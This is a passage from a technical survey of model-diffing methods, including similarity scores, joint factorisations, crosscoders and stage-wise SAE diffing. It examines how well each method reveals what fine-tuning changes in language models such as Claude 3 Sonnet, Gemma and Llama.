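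These results are evidence that the method finds a meaningful direction in the fine-tuned model, but not that fine-tuning introduced it. Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from eight values by how well a classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests, not by how well the method isolated what fine-tuning changed. The separation was measured only on the fine-tuned model's activations, so it could also appear if the base model already distinguished harmful requests.

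The sample is also too small to measure the base model's variance in every direction. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, but 1,000 centred activations can vary in at most 999 directions. In the other 3,097 or more, the base model's measured variance is zero whatever its true variance, so contrastive PCA applies no penalty there. With $\alpha$ at 100, the top direction is likely to lie almost entirely in the space spanned by these unpenalised directions. Projecting the base model's activations on fresh prompts onto that top direction would show whether the model really lacked the distinction.

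## Comparing whole networks, 2017 to 2024: similarity scores and joint factorisations

To compare whole networks, researchers ran two networks on the same inputs and paired the activations for each input. They used this pairing, which contrastive methods ignore, to compute one number for how similar the two sets of activations were.

Let $X$ hold the fine-tuned model's activations at some layer and $Y$ the base model's, with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $p$ coordinates. Row $i$ of both matrices comes from the same token, and each column has its average subtracted.

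### SVCCA

Two networks can encode the same information in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron can make them look unrelated. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, avoid this by comparing the spaces that the columns of $X$ and $Y$ span. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the directions along which each set of activations varies most, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest is mostly noise.
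2. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method from the 1930s. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on.

The correlations are

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \text{corr}(Xa_i,\ Yb_i)$$

and the SVCCA score is their average. Raghu and colleagues used it to compare each layer of an image classifier during training with the layers of the finished network. Layers near the input settled into their final form first.

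CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear change to the activations. Replacing $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is invertible, leaves the correlations unchanged because any weighted sum of the old columns is also a weighted sum of the new ones. This invariance is useful for attribution because the next layer's weights can undo such a change, as in the rotation example earlier. But it also hides real changes. If fine-tuning makes one feature ten times stronger, the score stays the same unless the change affects which directions survive the 99% cut.

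Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove a worse problem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Any score with this invariance gives the same result for all full-rank activations when there are at least as many coordinates as prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce any pattern over the prompts, so any two sets of activations correlate perfectly. The 99% cut helps only if it leaves far fewer directions than prompts.

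### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a score that compares relations between inputs. For each network separately, it takes the dot product of the activations on every pair of tokens. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the tables agree:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

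Here $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts averages, and HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and adds up the results. For plain dot products the formula reduces to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating all the activations leaves every dot product unchanged, and multiplying them all by one constant cancels in the fraction. Stretching a single direction does change the score.

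Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth, as it should be. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA and between 9.9% and 15.1% with SVCCA, depending on how they averaged the correlations. On Transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the scores did reasonably well. The test is also weak evidence of sensitivity to fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and its layers are easy to match.

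CKA can also be misleading with small samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites a finding that the standard score approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as coordinates increasingly outnumber rows. It recommends a debiased estimator. It also cites work that changed the score arbitrarily by shifting a subset of the activations, without changing the network's behaviour.

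### What one number per layer leaves out

The three-coordinate example from the previous section shows how the scores treat different changes. The base variances are 16, 4 and 1.

| What fine-tuning did | Average canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Halved coordinate 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Added 3 to coordinate 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Added a new signal of variance 2 to coordinate 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
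| All three changes | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Only rotated coordinates 1 and 2 by 90 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CCA treats all directions equally, so the new signal noticeably lowers the average CCA score. CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks, and the new signal is in the direction with the least variance. An analyst who relied on CKA would see the weakened old feature and almost miss the new one. The added constant changes neither score, because both subtract averages.

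The table also can't be used to infer the change from the score. A canonical correlation of 0.86 could equally come from a new signal of variance 32 on coordinate 1. So a low score at layer 20 is a reason to examine that layer, but it doesn't identify what changed there.

Averaging over tokens can also hide how similarity changes on domain-specific words. *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, compares a language model trained on text from several domains with models trained on one domain each. On a collection of how-to guides, with the most training data, the multi-domain model's last-layer SVCCA similarity to the health-only model fell from 0.56 to 0.34 as the models grew from a tenth of full size to full size. On health-specific words alone, it rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Common words dominate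 the overall score. In the thesis's book reviews, a domain-specific word occurred 75 times on average and a general word 7,696 times.

### Where instruction tuning changes Llama 2

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) applied CKA to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, on more than 60 language tasks at once. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each task alone to make a specialist. For each task, they took the activations on the last token of each instruction and compared both the base model and the instruction-tuned model with the specialist.

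- In layers 1 to 9, the base model was close to the specialists. The instruction-tuned model was further from them on many tasks, which they take as a sign that it had learned more general representations. They call these the shared layers.
- In layers 10 to 15, the instruction-tuned model became very similar to all the specialists. These are the transition layers.
- In layers 16 to 32, the similarity stayed high but slipped a little, and they call these the refinement layers. The base model's similarity had by then fallen, by very different amounts for different tasks.

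The base model was close to the specialists on sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and answering questions from memory, but far from them on translation, summarisation and turning structured data into text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already encoded the first group of tasks well. A more cautious reading is that fine-tuning on those tasks barely rearranged the activations on the last token.

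The study never compares the base model with the instruction-tuned model directly, so its layer map shows at which layers the instruction-tuned model resembles the specialists. That resemblance may partly come from what all the fine-tuned models learned, such as the instruction format. On seven tasks left out of training, the study could not identify transition layers, though in the later layers the instruction-tuned model was still closer to the specialists than the base model was.

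Small samples may also matter here, since each activation has 4,096 coordinates and some tasks had little data. Zhao reports no clear correlation between a task's data size and its CKA score, but for the instruction-tuned model the correlation is between −0.10 and −0.27 in every layer from 13 onwards. Small-sample bias would make the correlation negative, though this one is weak.

Model stitching tests whether one network's activations work in another, rather than scoring their similarity. The experimenter runs one network up to some layer, passes the activation through a trained linear map and lets the later layers of another network finish the computation. The map can undo a rotation, which plain patching can't. If the base model's early layers, stitched to the fine-tuned model's later layers, reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour, then the base activations already contained what those later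 layers need, in a form a linear map can extract. A failure would suggest that the early layers now compute something new. Like a similarity score, a stitch doesn't identify which feature changed.

### Splitting activations into shared and private parts

Naming a change requires a model of the activations themselves. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) describes CCA as a factor model of paired observations, with a Bayesian version that adds variation local to each data set. In the notation used here,

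$$x_i = A_x z_i + B_x u_i + \mu_x + \varepsilon_i, \qquad y_i = A_y z_i + B_y v_i + \mu_y + \varepsilon_i'$$

Both models share the factors $z_i$, while $u_i$ belongs only to the fine-tuned model and $v_i$ only to the base model. All the factors are independent with variance 1.

Unlike in Severson and colleagues' contrastive model, the base model can have private factors too, and each network has its own matrix for the shared factors, so those factors can change strength or direction. In the three-coordinate example, the halved coordinate becomes one shared factor with strength 4 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model. The new signal becomes a private factor with strength $\sqrt 2$. The added constant goes into $\mu_x$. A rotation would appear as a change in the shared factors' directions.

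This works because $x_i$ and $y_i$ contain the same $z_i$. Under the model, their cross-covariance is $A_xA_y^\top$. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ would reduce it to about zero, and every factor would look private.

Group factor analysis extends this to any number of data sets, as *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis* (2011) and Klami, Virtanen and colleagues (2014), in *Group Factor Analysis*, set out. For data set $m$,

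$$x_i^{(m)} = W^{(m)} z_i + \mu^{(m)} + \varepsilon_i^{(m)}, \qquad w_k^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{\alpha_k^{(m)}} I\big)$$

where $w_k^{(m)}$ is the column that factor $k$ writes in data set $m$. The fit learns a separate $\alpha_k^{(m)}$ for each column. When one becomes very large, the whole column shrinks to zero and data set $m$ stops using factor $k$. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand which factors are shared. *Sparse group factor analysis for biclustering of multiple data sources* (2015) lists the possible outcomes: a factor can belong to one data set, to all of them or to any subset. With a base model and two fine-tuned successors, a factor used only by the successors would be a candidate for something both rounds of fine-tuning introduced.

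The earlier ambiguities remain. A new feature that always fires in proportion to an old one still looks like a tilt in the old one's direction, and the result is a shared subspace and a private subspace rather than a list of features. Each factor is also non-zero on essentially every token, whereas a feature such as "request for dangerous instructions" should be zero on most text.

### The joint factorisation of multilingual models

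The Edinburgh group also factorised many comparisons at once, for languages rather than for instruction tuning. Zhao, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations*, trained one model on 33 languages and a separate model on each language, all from scratch. For each language $\ell$ they passed the same words through the multilingual model, giving a matrix $M_\ell$, and through that language's own model, giving $Q_\ell$. They then factorised all 33 cross-covariance matrices together:

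$$\Omega_\ell = Q_\ell^\top M_\ell \approx U_\ell\, \Sigma_\ell\, V^\top$$

The matrix $V$, shared by all languages, picks out directions in the multilingual model. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ gives the strength of each direction for language $\ell$, and $U_\ell$ maps the result into the coordinates of that language's own model. This method, PARAFAC2, dates from 1972. Its solution is unique if $U_\ell^\top U_\ell$ is the same for all $\ell$. Rows must be paired within each language but not across languages, so the French and Korean data can contain entirely different words.

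The diagonal of $\Sigma_\ell$ is the language's signature. The average signature fell from the lower layers to the upper ones, and the decline was significant in 28 of the 33 languages. The spread between languages narrowed up to layer 6 and then widened, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a language-neutral space in the middle of the network. Chinese and Japanese had unusually low signatures until the researchers rewrote both in the Latin alphabet and retrained the models. Clustering the signatures roughly recovered the Germanic, Romance and Slavic families.

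An analyst could apply the same factorisation to a base model and several fine-tuned successors, in place of the multilingual model and the single-language ones. This would find directions that the successors inherited and how strongly each successor still uses them. It would miss new features, because $\Omega_\ell$ contains only what varies together in both networks. In the three-coordinate example, the cross-covariance has entries 8, 4 and 1 whether or not fine-tuning added the new signal. For instruction tuning, the thesis switched to CKA on the grounds that language models have very many coordinates and the samples are often small.

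### Mostly preserved, or only apparently?

Much of the early evidence suggested that fine-tuning leaves most existing structure in place. In *Layer by Layer*, fine-tuning on a single task barely changed the early layers. According to the thesis, this agrees with older work on BERT, including a 2020 study by Merchant and colleagues, in which lower layers were general and upper layers more specific to the task. In 2024 Connor Kissane and three co-authors published the post *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. If an SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct a chat model's activations, most of the SAE's directions must still be useful.

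Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, challenges this picture. The paper cites the same post as evidence that an SAE's reconstructions can be fragile after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, each on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), handling harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy was trained on only 50 examples, the others on 2,000 each. Chopra then computed the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, token by token, and did the same for the latents of an SAE trained on the starting model and kept frozen. The results below are for layer 22 of 26, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents.

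| Task | Cosine of activations | Cosine of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations mask a substantial change in meaning. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest value, its results table 0.557.)

The raw cosine makes the change look smaller than it is. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28% as long as either of them. A vector common to all tokens would inflate the cosine further. If that vector made up 24/25 of each activation's squared length, fine-tuning could replace everything else with something unrelated and the cosine would still be 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so its latents are less affected. Chopra does not report the activations' cosine after subtracting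 their average, which would show how much of the gap the common vector explains.

But the latents' cosine can also exaggerate a change. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 1.99, ten latents are at 2.00 and four more are at 1.98. If fine-tuning lowers four of the ten by 0.02 and raises the four inactive ones by 0.02, the cosine of the values before thresholding is above 0.999. After thresholding, only six of the ten active latents are the same, so the cosine is 0.6. Large dictionaries may also contain several latents with similar directions, and a swap between two of them would lower the latents' cosine while barely changing the reconstruction.

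The table shows that the drop depends on more than how far the activations moved. Tool calling moved them slightly more than WildJailbreak did, but its latents changed much less. The difference could come from what each round of fine-tuning changed, or from the test texts, which differed between tasks and numbered only 13 for tool calling.

The study omits two measurements that would help to separate hidden change from an artefact of the SAE. One is the SAE's reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning, because latents mean little on activations that the SAE can no longer reconstruct. The other is a baseline that adds random changes to the starting model's activations, equal in size to those from fine-tuning. If the random changes also lowered the cosine similarity of the latents to about 0.56, the figure would reflect thresholds more than fine-tuning. Until someone runs that test,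 0.557 is weak evidence about how many features changed.

Chopra's claim that safety training mainly alters early layers is weaker still. It rests on a count of 30 features switching on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By cosine similarity, safety training changed layer 7 no more than mathematics training did (0.998 against 0.996 for the activations, and 0.898 against 0.894 for the latents).

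## Crosscoders, October 2024: one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is, roughly, an SAE trained on both networks instead of one. The joint factorisations also fit both networks at once, but their factors are active on almost every token, while an SAE's latents fire on few. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced crosscoders in October 2024 to follow features through the layers of a single network, and then used them to compare two networks.

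A crosscoder matches latents across the two models during training. An analyst could instead train an SAE on each model and then match the latents that fire on the same texts, but Lindsey and colleagues expect the randomness of SAE training to make this hard.

### One encoder, two decoders

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes in their paired activations. Its encoder computes a single strength for each latent $j$ from the two activations together:

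$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h_{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{ft}}\cdot h_{\text{ft}}(x) + c_j\big)$$

The vectors $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{ft}}$ hold the weights with which the latent reads each activation, $c_j$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoders then rebuild each model's activation from these shared strengths, using a separate set of directions and a separate constant vector, called the bias, for each model:

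$$\hat h_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

Up to this point, a crosscoder is the same as an SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end into a single vector.

Because the encoder takes both activations as input, it can subtract one from the other. In the three-coordinate example, fine-tuning added an independent signal to coordinate 3, which already varied in the base model. A latent with weight 1 on coordinate 3 of the fine-tuned activation and weight −1 on coordinate 3 of the base activation responds only to the added signal. Contrastive PCA can't do this because it ignores the pairing.

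### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|h_{\text{ft}} - \hat h_{\text{ft}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2\big)$$

Researchers usually fix an SAE's directions at length one, but a crosscoder has to let the lengths vary because they are used to compare the two models. The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths, so training can't reduce it just by making the strengths smaller and the directions proportionally longer.

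For an SAE on the joined vector, the natural penalty would use the joint length $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|^2}$. The choice between the sum and the joint length matters a great deal. Suppose a latent always fires with strength 1, and the ideal lengths, ignoring the penalty, would be 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0.3 for the base model. With $\lambda = 0.8$:

- The sum takes 0.4 off each length and stops at zero. The lengths become 0.6 and 0, so the latent looks specific to the fine-tuned model.
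- The joint length shrinks both by the same factor, to about 0.62 and 0.19. The latent still writes to both models.

The two penalties differ when the base length is near zero. Under the sum, increasing the length from zero adds as much penalty as any later increase of the same size, so the length stays at zero unless the increase reduces the error by more than that. Under the joint length, a small increase from zero adds almost no penalty when the other direction is already long, because $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ is nearly flat around $b = 0$. Any faint or accidental trace in the base activation is then enough to give the latent a base direction.

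A joint length also favours merging latents that often fire together, even if they stand for different things. Two model-specific latents with directions of length 1 have a total penalty of 2. Merging them into one latent that writes to both models reduces the penalty to 1.41. If the two lengths are summed instead, the merged latent's penalty is still 2.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that a joint length does not produce model-specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and suggest it for uses where model-specific features don't matter. In the example, the base model did contain the feature, at 0.3, but the sum penalty erased it. This kind of erasure is one source of the false fine-tuned-only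 latents that researchers found in 2025.

### Relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a score from 0 to 1. Minder and colleagues define it as

$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)} + 1\right)$$

A latent that only the base model uses scores 0, one that both use equally scores 0.5, and one that only the fine-tuned model uses scores 1. Other papers, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), use the simpler ratio $\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| / (\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)$. The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

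The table shows what an ideal crosscoder would give for the changes discussed in earlier sections, if the penalty were too small to distort the lengths. (Strengths can't be negative, so a coordinate that varies around zero really needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, with the same score.)

| What fine-tuning did | Base length | Fine-tuned length | Relative decoder norm | Simple ratio | Cosine of the two directions |
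|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halved a direction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Multiplied a direction by √3 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Added an independent new signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Rotated a direction by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added a feature that always fires at half the strength of an old one | 1 | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
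| Added a constant to a direction | no latent | no latent | none | none | none |

A crosscoder separates several changes that the earlier methods confused. It gives the new signal its own latent, with a score of 1, while the amplified signal scores 0.71. Contrastive PCA could not distinguish these two signals. Pure rotation also no longer looks like a lost feature and a new one.

A new feature that always fires at half the strength of an old one remains hidden, because hiding it lowers the penalty. When the old feature has strength 1, the penalty for separate latents is 2 for the old feature plus 0.5 for the new one, or 2.5 in total, while the penalty for a single latent whose direction is tilted in the fine-tuned model is 2.12.

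The added constant doesn't produce a latent because the bias terms absorb it. In the three-coordinate example, $b^{\text{ft}} - b^{\text{base}}$ would be $(0, 3, 0)$. Storing the shift in the biases adds nothing to the penalty, whereas a latent that fired on every token would add to it each time. A commenter on an open replication of the method suggested that the bias would also absorb a feature that fine-tuning made active all the time. An analyst who only lists latents would miss either change, although comparing the two biases could reveal it.

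The lengths depend on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat model, which raised the scores. The replication's code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales each model's activations to the same average length before training. This removes any uniform change of scale, but it can create false differences. If the constant added to coordinate 2 were 30 instead of 3, the rescaling would shrink everything else in the fine-tuned model to about a seventh, and unchanged features would score around 0.07.

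Researchers also draw the boundaries between groups differently. Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6 on their measure, and specific to one model if it scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. The replication calls a latent shared if its simple ratio is between 0.3 and 0.7. The halved direction is therefore shared in the replication, where its ratio is 0.33, but belongs to no group under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, where it scores 0.25.

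### The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic released in 2024, and of its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clusters. Nearly all the latents were shared, and between four and five thousand were specific to each model, about 1% of the dictionary in total.

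Some base-only latents fired on the kind of human-assistant conversations that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues say they hand-picked their examples and most model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable. When they instead started from a token of interest and looked at which latents fired there, they often found interpretable ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later offered an explanation for why some model-specific latents were unclear. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, the model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, often on unrelated texts. A shared latent is penalized for two directions but reduces the error in two models, so if it is worth having, its net benefit is twice that of a comparable model-specific latent. When latents are scarce, a model-specific latent has to cover several things at once to be worth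 including.

They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. With 300 shared features, 75 specific to each model and 4,096 latents, shared and model-specific latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 specific to each model and only 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents fired more often. Dictionaries for real language models probably resemble the second case, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything in a model. If so, counting the four to five thousand fine-tuned-only latents in Sonnet is a poor way to measure how much fine-tuning added, because one latent may combine several changes.

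The near-equal numbers of model-specific latents in the two models are also odd, because taken literally they would mean that fine-tuning removed about as many features as it added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding this symmetry in their own models. Training only on general text, without chat transcripts, cut the number of model-specific latents by about 20% but did not make the counts less equal. In their first artificial data set, the counts followed the true numbers. The symmetry appeared when they instead gave both models the same features but had those features fire on partly different texts in each model.

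The architecture explains why, since a latent has a single activation strength shared by both models and can't fire in one while staying silent in the other. If fine-tuning moves a feature to new contexts, the crosscoder needs one latent for texts where the feature is active only in the base model and another for texts where it is active only in the fine-tuned model. The symmetry is therefore a reason to suspect that many of the model-specific latents in Sonnet are old features that fire in new contexts, although Mishra-Sharma and colleagues treat this as only a partial explanation.

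Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which is good evidence that fine-tuning had not rotated the whole representation, at least in this layer. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the two directions were barely related or even opposite. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but did not look into it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents of this kind tend to fire on specific contexts and often on a single token. An analyst who sorts latents only by relative decoder norm will group them with the unchanged ones, because their decoder vectors have similar lengths in both models.

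### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic did not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers could not check the result on the same models. Within the month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with public weights, and its chat version. They used these settings:

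- 16,384 latents, trained on the activations entering layer 14, near the middle of the network
- 400 million tokens, half from a large collection of general text (the Pile) and half from real conversations with chatbots (LMSYS-Chat-1M)
- $\lambda = 2$, reached gradually over the first 5% of training
- No activations from the first token of each text, which tend to be abnormally large and might have destabilised training

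The three clusters appeared again, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. As with Sonnet, most shared latents had closely aligned directions and a few had unrelated or opposed ones. The crosscoder's code initializes each latent's two directions independently at random, so the alignment came from training.

Kissane and colleagues did not find this symmetry, and could not say whether its absence was a property of Gemma or a result of their setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took the absence as a sign that the equal counts in Anthropic's models come from the models or the training, not from crosscoders in general.

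The latents that Kissane and colleagues showed were again hand-picked. One chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. A base-specific one seemed to fire when the assistant began to respond. They compared the base-specific latent to a base-only latent in Sonnet that fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, and guessed that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace outdated representations of such exchanges. The shared latents were easier to interpret but less interesting. One fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely.

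On average, 81 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained 78% of the variance in both models. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the crosscoder preserved about 95% of performance, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%.

That figure overstates the crosscoder's quality because the baseline is a model with a middle layer zeroed, which predicts very badly. The crosscoder's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.49 natural-log units for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, so the probability a model gave to the correct next token typically fell by more than a third. The dictionary therefore missed much of what the models compute. It could easily have missed a rare feature introduced by fine-tuning, since leaving one out barely raises the average error.

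### What a crosscoder assumes

Crosscoders need activations from both models on the same text. Without this pairing nothing would look shared, as in group factor analysis. A base model and its successor usually split text into the same tokens, so their activations are simple to pair token by token. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which tokenise text differently, so they had to align matching stretches of text.

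The layers must also match. Using the same layer number in the base and fine-tuned models is the obvious choice. But if fine-tuning caused the model to compute a feature two layers earlier, a crosscoder trained on a layer between the old and new positions would find the feature only in the fine-tuned model, although both models have it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest covering several layers at once when the right match is unclear.

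Like an SAE, a crosscoder treats activations as sums of a few active directions. A shared latent also requires the feature's strength in one model to be a fixed multiple of its strength in the other on every text.

The crosscoder also identifies a feature by when it fires. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a network, identified a feature by its direction. Lindsey and colleagues argue for letting the direction vary because, in their experiments across the layers of one network, features often kept firing on the same texts while their directions changed substantially. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found similar changes during pretraining. They trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia language models, and most features changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that the directions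 before and after were nearly perpendicular.

In a crosscoder, two different concepts look like one feature if they are active on the same texts. Suppose the base model has a direction for "dangerous request" and fine-tuning replaces it with a direction for "refuse this", active on the same requests. The crosscoder would show one shared latent with a low cosine similarity between its two decoder vectors, just as it would if fine-tuning had rotated the direction without changing its meaning. Telling these cases apart takes an intervention, such as steering each model with its own direction.

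### Shared and salient factors again

Group factor analysis is the older model closest to the crosscoder. Each of its factors also has its own vector for every data set, and *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis* already measures a factor's strength by the length of that vector. The crosscoder's sum of lengths plays the same role as that method's $\alpha$ parameters, since it can switch a latent off in one model and keep it in the other. The crosscoder adds sparsity, which allows more latents than dimensions and favours particular directions instead of only a subspace.

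The crosscoder's fine-tuned-only latents correspond to the salient factors in the contrastive latent variable model of Severson and colleagues, its shared latents to the shared factors, and its biases to the separate means. Unlike their model, a crosscoder can also represent features that fine-tuning removed or weakened.

Contrastive models separate shared from specific features by design, as Abid and Zou did by setting the salient code to zero for the background. In a crosscoder, no latent starts out as shared or specific, and the analyst sorts them after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models. The analyst doesn't have to guess how many features fine-tuning added, but the split depends on the sparsity penalty. Jiralerspong and Bricken returned to a built-in split by reserving a fixed share of the latents for each model, with no decoder vector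 in the other model. On artificial data, their version recovered more of the model-specific features than the standard crosscoder, but it usually also labelled more shared features as specific.

Both versions leave open which text to run the two models on. Half of Kissane and colleagues' training text was conversation, and they marked the speakers with plain labels because Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model. A feature that fires only on that format's special markers would therefore never have fired on their data.

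## Fine-tuning the dictionary, December 2024: separating new data from new weights

A crosscoder compares both models on the same text, and its latents depend on what that text contains. Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues published in December 2024, varies the text separately from the model. It starts with an SAE for the base model, trains it further on the fine-tuned model or on the fine-tuning text, and measures how much each latent's direction changes.

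Continuing to train one SAE avoids most of the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries. Each latent keeps its index, so the analyst can compare the same latent before and after. This also takes much less data than training a new SAE. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 5 million tokens of further training made a Mistral-7B SAE about as good on the chat model as one trained from scratch on 800 million. The starting SAE must still roughly fit the new model, and it did not for Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually different from the base model's.

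Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked whether latents keep their positions. They compared each of about 426,000 latents for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that reads images and text, with the whole starting dictionary. About 96.4% had kept their direction, 3.4% had changed direction but kept their position, and 0.2% were new. None had moved to another position.

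### Two models, two kinds of text

Stage-wise diffing uses all four combinations of model and text, each with a letter:

| | General text | Fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (new text only) |
| Fine-tuned model | M (new weights only) | F (both) |

The SAE starts at S and reaches F by two paths. On the path S→D→F it meets the new text first and the new weights afterwards. On S→M→F the order is reversed. Each arrow is another round of SAE training. The analyst then takes two cosine similarities for every latent, one for each path's last step:

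$$c_{\text{weights}} = \cos\big(d^{D},\, d^{F}\big), \qquad c_{\text{text}} = \cos\big(d^{M},\, d^{F'}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction. $F$ and $F'$ are separate SAEs because the two paths reach the same combination of data and weights through different steps. Bricken and colleagues count a latent as changed only if both cosines are below 0.7, meaning that its direction turned by more than about 46 degrees in the last step of each path.

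Made-up cosines for four latents show why one path is not enough:

| Latent | S→D (new text) | D→F (new weights) | S→M (new weights) | M→F (new text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, never turns | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Drift, turns with the weights on any text | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| The word "HATE", turns with the text in any model | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
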